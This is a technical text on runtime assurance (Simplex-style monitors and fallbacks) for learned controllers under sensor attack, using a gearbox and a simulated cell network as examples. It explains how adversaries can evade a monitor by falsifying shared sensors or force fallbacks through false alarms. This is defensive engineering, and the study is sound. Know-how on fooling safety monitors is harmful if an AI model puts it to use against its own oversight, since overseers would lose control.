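The check in step 2 depends on three nested sets of states. The largest, the safe set, contains every state that breaks no safety rule. The second, the recoverable set, contains the safe states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the safe set but not the recoverable set, because it has broken no rule yet but can no longer stop in time. For a rover whose fallback is to brake, *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable states as those in which the braking distance v²/(2a) is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle, where v is the speed and a is the maximum deceleration.

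The trigger set is even smaller than the recoverable set, and the monitor leaves the unverified controller in charge only while the state is inside the trigger set. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common way to find the trigger set is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one time step.

Suppose that the gearbox's fallback is to shift up, that the engine can gain 50 RPM between readings, and that a gear change now takes as long as the interval between two readings. For requirement R3 the sets are then:

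| Set | True engine speed | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Up to 6,000 RPM | R3 |
| Recoverable | Up to 5,950 RPM | The engine can gain 50 RPM during the fallback's upshift |
| Trigger | Up to 5,900 RPM | The engine can gain 50 RPM before the monitor's next reading |

The monitor also checks the proposed command, so it blocks a downshift that would over-rev the engine, whether the policy issued it or an attacker inserted it upstream of the monitor.

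According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in the original design kept control permanently once it had taken over. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the main controller regains control when the system is safe and stable. Phan and colleagues return control when a simulation predicts no further takeover in the near future, or when the state is far enough from the trigger boundary. They also retrain the learned controller while the fallback is in control. Retraining makes sense after an ordinary error, but an adversary who can cause takeovers with false readings could also influence the training.

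### Where the no-adversary assumption goes

The safety argument does not depend on how the policy works. If an adversary has poisoned the gearbox's table or planted a backdoor in it, the monitor still orders an upshift above 5,900 RPM. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the team does not have to repeat the proof when the main controller changes, which is particularly useful for an online learner. They add that the team still needs some confidence in the main controller, even with this design.

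The argument depends on the true engine speed. Phan and colleagues explicitly assume that the controllers have access to the full state. If the gearbox's monitor uses the same tachometer as the policy and an adversary makes it read 5% low, the monitor receives 5,700 RPM when the engine is at 6,000 and does not intervene. With runtime assurance, AD3 therefore has to hold for the monitor's measurements instead of for the policy.

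The team can allow for small measurement errors by lowering the monitor's trigger. If the tachometer can be off by up to 5%, the monitor has to act once the reading exceeds 0.95 × 5,900, or 5,605 RPM. This doesn't help if the adversary can make the tachometer report any value.

Protection against ordinary faults can give an adversary an opening. The F-16's system was required not to act if a subsystem it relied on had failed, because with a failed navigation unit the aircraft might roll upside down and pull towards the ground. But an adversary who could imitate such a failure might use this rule to switch the protection off.

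### Counting sensors

Suppose p sensors measure the same quantity without noise, and an adversary can make up to q of them report anything. If p is at least q + 1, at least one sensor is uncorrupted, so either all the readings agree and are correct, or they differ and the monitor can raise an alarm. If p is at least 2q + 1, at least q + 1 sensors report the true value and at most q report a false one, so the majority reading is correct.

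Suppose three tachometers read 6,100, 6,100 and 5,500 RPM. If at most one is false, the true speed must be 6,100, because a true speed of 5,500 would mean that two were false. If two may be false, the monitor can still detect that at least one reading is wrong, but it can't determine whether one is too low or two are too high.

Real tachometers differ slightly even without an attack. If at most one of three readings is false, the monitor can use the middle one, which is either genuine or lies between two genuine readings. If the genuine readings are accurate to within 5%, so is the middle one. The trigger at 5,605 RPM then protects the engine even if an adversary can set one tachometer to any value.

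The number q has to include every sensor that an adversary can reach together, such as three tachometers that share one cable.

### When sensors measure different things

Few systems have several copies of every sensor. More often the sensors measure different quantities that the physics connects, as the gear ratio connects wheel speed to engine speed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend the counting rule to such systems when they obey linear equations:

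x(t+1) = A x(t),

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the state, y is the list of measurements, and e is the adversary's changes. The changes can be any size but affect at most q sensors, and the set of affected sensors stays the same throughout.

A program can always recover the true state from T rounds of measurements exactly when every difference z between two possible starting states affects more than 2q sensors. Sensor i counts if the i-th entry of

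C Aᵗ z

is non-zero in at least one of the rounds t = 0 to T − 1.

To see why the number is 2q, suppose only 2q sensors respond to the difference between two states, and split them into two groups of q. Some readings fit the first state if the first group is falsified, and also fit the second state if the second group is falsified. Each explanation requires only q false sensors, so no calculation on the readings can determine which is right. If more than 2q sensors respond, at least one explanation requires more than q false sensors, and the program can rule it out.

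The condition is called 2q-sparse observability because the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2q are removed. With p copies of one sensor, every difference between two states affects all p, so the condition becomes the counting rule, p > 2q. An adversary who wants the readings to match a different state has to falsify every sensor that would reveal the difference, so the system can detect an attack, though not necessarily correct it, if every difference affects more than q sensors.

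Several rounds of measurements can help because two different states may give the same readings at first. For example, two cars at the same place with different speeds give the same position reading now but different readings a second later. If the state consists of n quantities, rounds after the n-th don't help further. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for almost all linear systems with p sensors, the state can be recovered whenever fewer than p/2 sensors are false, which is the best possible limit.

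*Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* (2016) assumes a stronger adversary, who can attack a different set of sensors at each step. Fawzi and colleagues consider this unrealistic because such an adversary would keep giving up sensors they already controlled. Their objection seems right for an attacker who has to break into each sensor, but less so for one who can point a radio transmitter at one receiver after another.

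### The condition for a monitor

In a single-author preprint, Al-Eryani applies sparse observability to runtime assurance. The evidence is proofs and simulations of the mobile network described earlier. The state is how far each cell's load is from its target, and a deviation of 1 counts as overload.

He considers a monitor that takes control from the learned controller only once the state has left the trigger set. Such a monitor keeps the system safe against every behaviour of the learned controller and every attack on up to q measurement channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. If it is, the monitor can calculate the true state, and the usual Simplex argument applies. If it isn't, a state inside the trigger set and an unsafe state can produce identical readings, so a monitor that leaves the learned controller in charge in the former must also do so in the latter.

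The theorem requires linear equations, no measurement noise, no delay in reacting and an adversary who keeps to the same channels. For the "only if" part, the learned controller must also be able to bring the system into the hidden unsafe state. In the simulated six-cell ring network, the controller could do this only with three or more actuators. With noise, the "only if" part still holds, but sparse observability no longer guarantees safety with certainty.

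The ring has eight channels, six based on handset reports and two on counters inside base stations. Fawzi and colleagues' result implies that almost any system with eight sensors can correct three false ones. The ring tolerates only one, however, because it is symmetric and a certain difference in load registers on only four of the eight channels.

A team could easily miss this weakness. When Al-Eryani estimated the equations from 400 samples of the simulated network's output, the exact test indicated that the network could tolerate three false channels, when it can tolerate only one. Small errors in the estimates had broken the symmetry, so the hidden difference was visible in principle on more channels, but far too faint to be useful. He therefore recommends stating how large an effect must be to count as visible. With a threshold of 0.001, the test on the estimated equations gave the correct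 answer of one.

The adversary also has to know the equations very accurately. The attack left a detectable trace in 92% of trials when the adversary's version was wrong by 1%, and in 76% when it was wrong by 0.5%.

### Safety at the price of availability

When the readings fit several states, the monitor needs a rule for what to do. Al-Eryani compares five monitors under the same attack on the ring, without noise. The safe set ends at a deviation of 1.

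| Monitor's rule | Left the safe set | Largest deviation | Fallback took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the explanation that suits the adversary | Yes, at step 16 | 52.9 | Never |
| Use the state that fits the readings best on average | No | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Hand over whenever the explanations disagree | No | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Hand over if any possible state is outside the trigger set | No | 0.580 | Step 13 |
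| The same, but without updating old estimates to the present | Yes, at step 16 | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The fourth rule is the most useful. It lets the learned controller keep control for eight steps longer than the third rule does. Al-Eryani proves that its monitor never misses a dangerous state, even without sparse observability, as long as the number of false channels and the noise stay within their stated limits, because the true state is then always one of the possible states. Under these conditions, poor sensors cause unnecessary takeovers instead of missed ones. The second rule also kept the network safe, but only in this one test and without a guarantee.

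When up to two of the three tachometer readings may be false, the fourth rule means acting on the highest reading. At least one reading is genuine, so without noise the true speed can't be above the highest reading, and the engine is safe. But someone who controls a single tachometer can make it report 6,100 RPM at any moment and force an upshift.

Better sensors limit this kind of interference but can't end it, because an adversary can still trigger the fallback without falsifying anything. Al-Eryani concludes that the design turns a safety failure into a loss of availability, while the adversary still controls when the system switches to the fallback.

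How much a false alarm matters depends on the fallback. If a gearbox shifts up early, the vehicle accelerates more slowly, which its owner might barely notice. A sudden pull-up in a fighter aircraft is much more disruptive. During research for the F-16's system, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. An adversary might therefore remove the protection just by causing false alarms.

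### A fallback that doesn't know the true state

Al-Eryani's guarantee also assumes that the fallback works once it has control. But a fallback usually needs measurements too, and if the monitor can't determine the true state, the fallback can't either.

If the engine's true speed could be either 5,500 or 6,100 RPM, shifting up is right in both cases. But if it could be either 1,500 or 6,100 RPM, no command is safe in both cases. With a gear ratio of 1.6, shifting up would take an engine at 1,500 RPM down to about 940, below the 1,000 RPM minimum in requirement R4. Staying in gear would leave an engine at 6,100 RPM above its limit.

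Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, address this problem for an aircraft that taxis along a runway in a simulator. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images of 8 × 16 pixels, and an adversary can change every pixel by a small amount. Their safety filter works in three steps:

1. It uses propagated bounds to find every position and heading that the true image could correspond to.
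2. It checks whether the planned steering is safe for all of them, assuming the worst disturbances.
3. If it isn't, the filter chooses the steering with the best worst case.

The filter kept the aircraft on the runway during an attack that made it leave the runway from the same starting point when the filter was not used. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, fast enough for a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds.

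The safety proof has two main assumptions. Near the boundary of the region from which the aircraft can stay safe, steering in the same direction must help in every state the aircraft might be in, and the attack must be weak enough to keep the set of possible states small. An aircraft that might be at either the left or the right edge of the runway would violate both assumptions, because steering away from one edge means steering towards the other. The team can check the first assumption in advance, but the system has to check the second while it runs. The filter also protects only against pixel changes within the limit it was designed for.

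### Learned shields

Researchers in reinforcement learning often call a monitor with a fallback a shield. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2020) tested shields in which both the monitor and the fallback are learned. When a classifier predicts that the current state will lead to a failure, a second policy takes over. This design needs no model of the system, but neither part is verified.

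The adversary shifts the real state slightly, as a bump in the ground might shift a robot, so the shield still receives true measurements. Across 20 simulated controllers, including walking robots and an F-16, the shields prevented between 82.6% and 100% of the attacks that had worked without them.

The researchers then searched for new attacks on the shielded controllers, which had 23% to 100% fewer unsafe states than the unshielded controllers. For the humanoid robot, the shield stopped 91.9% of the old attacks but reduced the unsafe states in the new search by only 23%. A learned shield can help, but it needs its own adversarial testing and can't replace the verified fallback in a Simplex safety argument.

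### Adding a trusted channel

A trusted channel is a measurement that the adversary in the threat model cannot falsify. In Al-Eryani's ring, the counters inside the base stations are trusted, and the number of them makes a large difference:

| Trusted counters | False channels tolerated if any channel may be false | False channels tolerated if only handset channels may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
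| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

Three counters are enough to determine the load of every cell without the handset channels. If the adversary can reach only the six handset channels, the monitor can ignore them all, however many are false, and a fourth counter adds nothing.

The position of the counters matters too. The network tolerated two false channels with two counters in neighbouring cells, but only one with the counters as far apart as possible. Al-Eryani warns against turning this into a rule, because a different network could give the opposite result. The task is to choose counters so that every hidden difference affects at least one of them. Finding the cheapest choice is hard in general, but a simple method that repeatedly adds the most useful counter found it in all five cases he tried.

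Agreement between several learned programs is not a trusted channel if all the programs rely on measurements the adversary can reach. Al-Eryani simulated five programs that rated each other's reliability by how well their reports matched. The ratings exposed a program that was wrong, but under his attack every program processed false readings correctly. No rating fell below 0.48, where 1 is full trust, even though the network left its safe set.

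For the gearbox, a sealed engine controller's count of ignition pulses could serve as a trusted channel. If the count withstands tampering tests, the monitor could enforce R3 using only that count, not the tachometers.

### Narrowing the safety condition

A monitor has to determine only whether the state is safe, not what the complete state is. A narrower definition of safety can make this easier. Al-Eryani's ring tolerates one false channel when safety means that none of the six cells is overloaded. It tolerates two when safety depends only on one particular cell or on two cells on opposite sides of the ring, and three when safety depends only on the total load. The hidden difference leaves the total unchanged, so the monitor doesn't have to detect it.

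The gain from using the total load depends on the network and on how safety is defined. When the safety condition included three cells, the ring again tolerated only one false channel. Across 32 simulated networks, using the total load helped in 78%, but never in those where the cells formed a one-way chain.

However, the monitor no longer protects whatever the team leaves out. If only the total load counts, one cell can be badly overloaded while its neighbours are empty. In the gearbox, a monitor that enforces only R3 can shift up without violating it when the true speed might be either 1,500 or 6,100 RPM. The engine may then drop below 1,000 RPM, which is much better than destroying it but could still be dangerous if the car stalls in traffic.

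### Giving the fallback more authority

A stronger fallback can recover from more states, so the monitor can wait longer before it intervenes. Al-Eryani requires the fallback to have more control over the system than the learned program, since otherwise the fallback might be unable to undo what the program did.

He also tested how much an adversary can do without falsifying measurements. In a simulation with individual phone sessions, the adversary's handsets added real traffic to one cell. The design kept the network safe with up to two extra sessions per period but not with five. The monitor had correct measurements and properly handed control to the fallback, but the fallback could not handle that much load.

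The gearbox's fallback could also cut the fuel supply. If this stopped the engine speed from rising during the upshift, the recoverable set would extend to 6,000 RPM and the fallback could trigger at 5,950 RPM. But anyone who can trigger the fallback could then also cut the fuel, perhaps while the driver is overtaking a lorry. Giving a fallback more authority reduces the number of interruptions but can make each one more harmful.

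### Accepting more interruptions

The remaining choice is to let the fallback take over more often. For the monitor that considers every possible state, Al-Eryani derives when the learned controller can work without unnecessary interruptions:

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀).

Here v is a limit on the measurement noise, τ is the deviation at which the monitor hands control to the fallback, and τ₀ is the deviation up to which the learned controller should be free to act. The margin γ measures how strongly any safety-relevant difference shows in the measurements after any 2q channels are removed. In his example γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the condition holds for noise up to about 0.046. With noisier sensors, the operator has to lower τ₀, or raise τ if the fallback can still recover from the larger deviation.

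In the gearbox, a 5% error budget makes the monitor trigger at a reading of 5,605 RPM, but the learned policy in the earlier example shifts up at 5,750. The fallback would therefore make nearly every upshift under full acceleration, and the learned policy would contribute little. With a trusted sensor accurate to 1%, the monitor would trigger at 5,841 RPM, so the policy could shift first.

If the team accepts frequent interruptions, it should decide before release who may switch the monitor off and how many false takeovers would justify that. Otherwise an annoyed driver or mechanic will probably make the decision.
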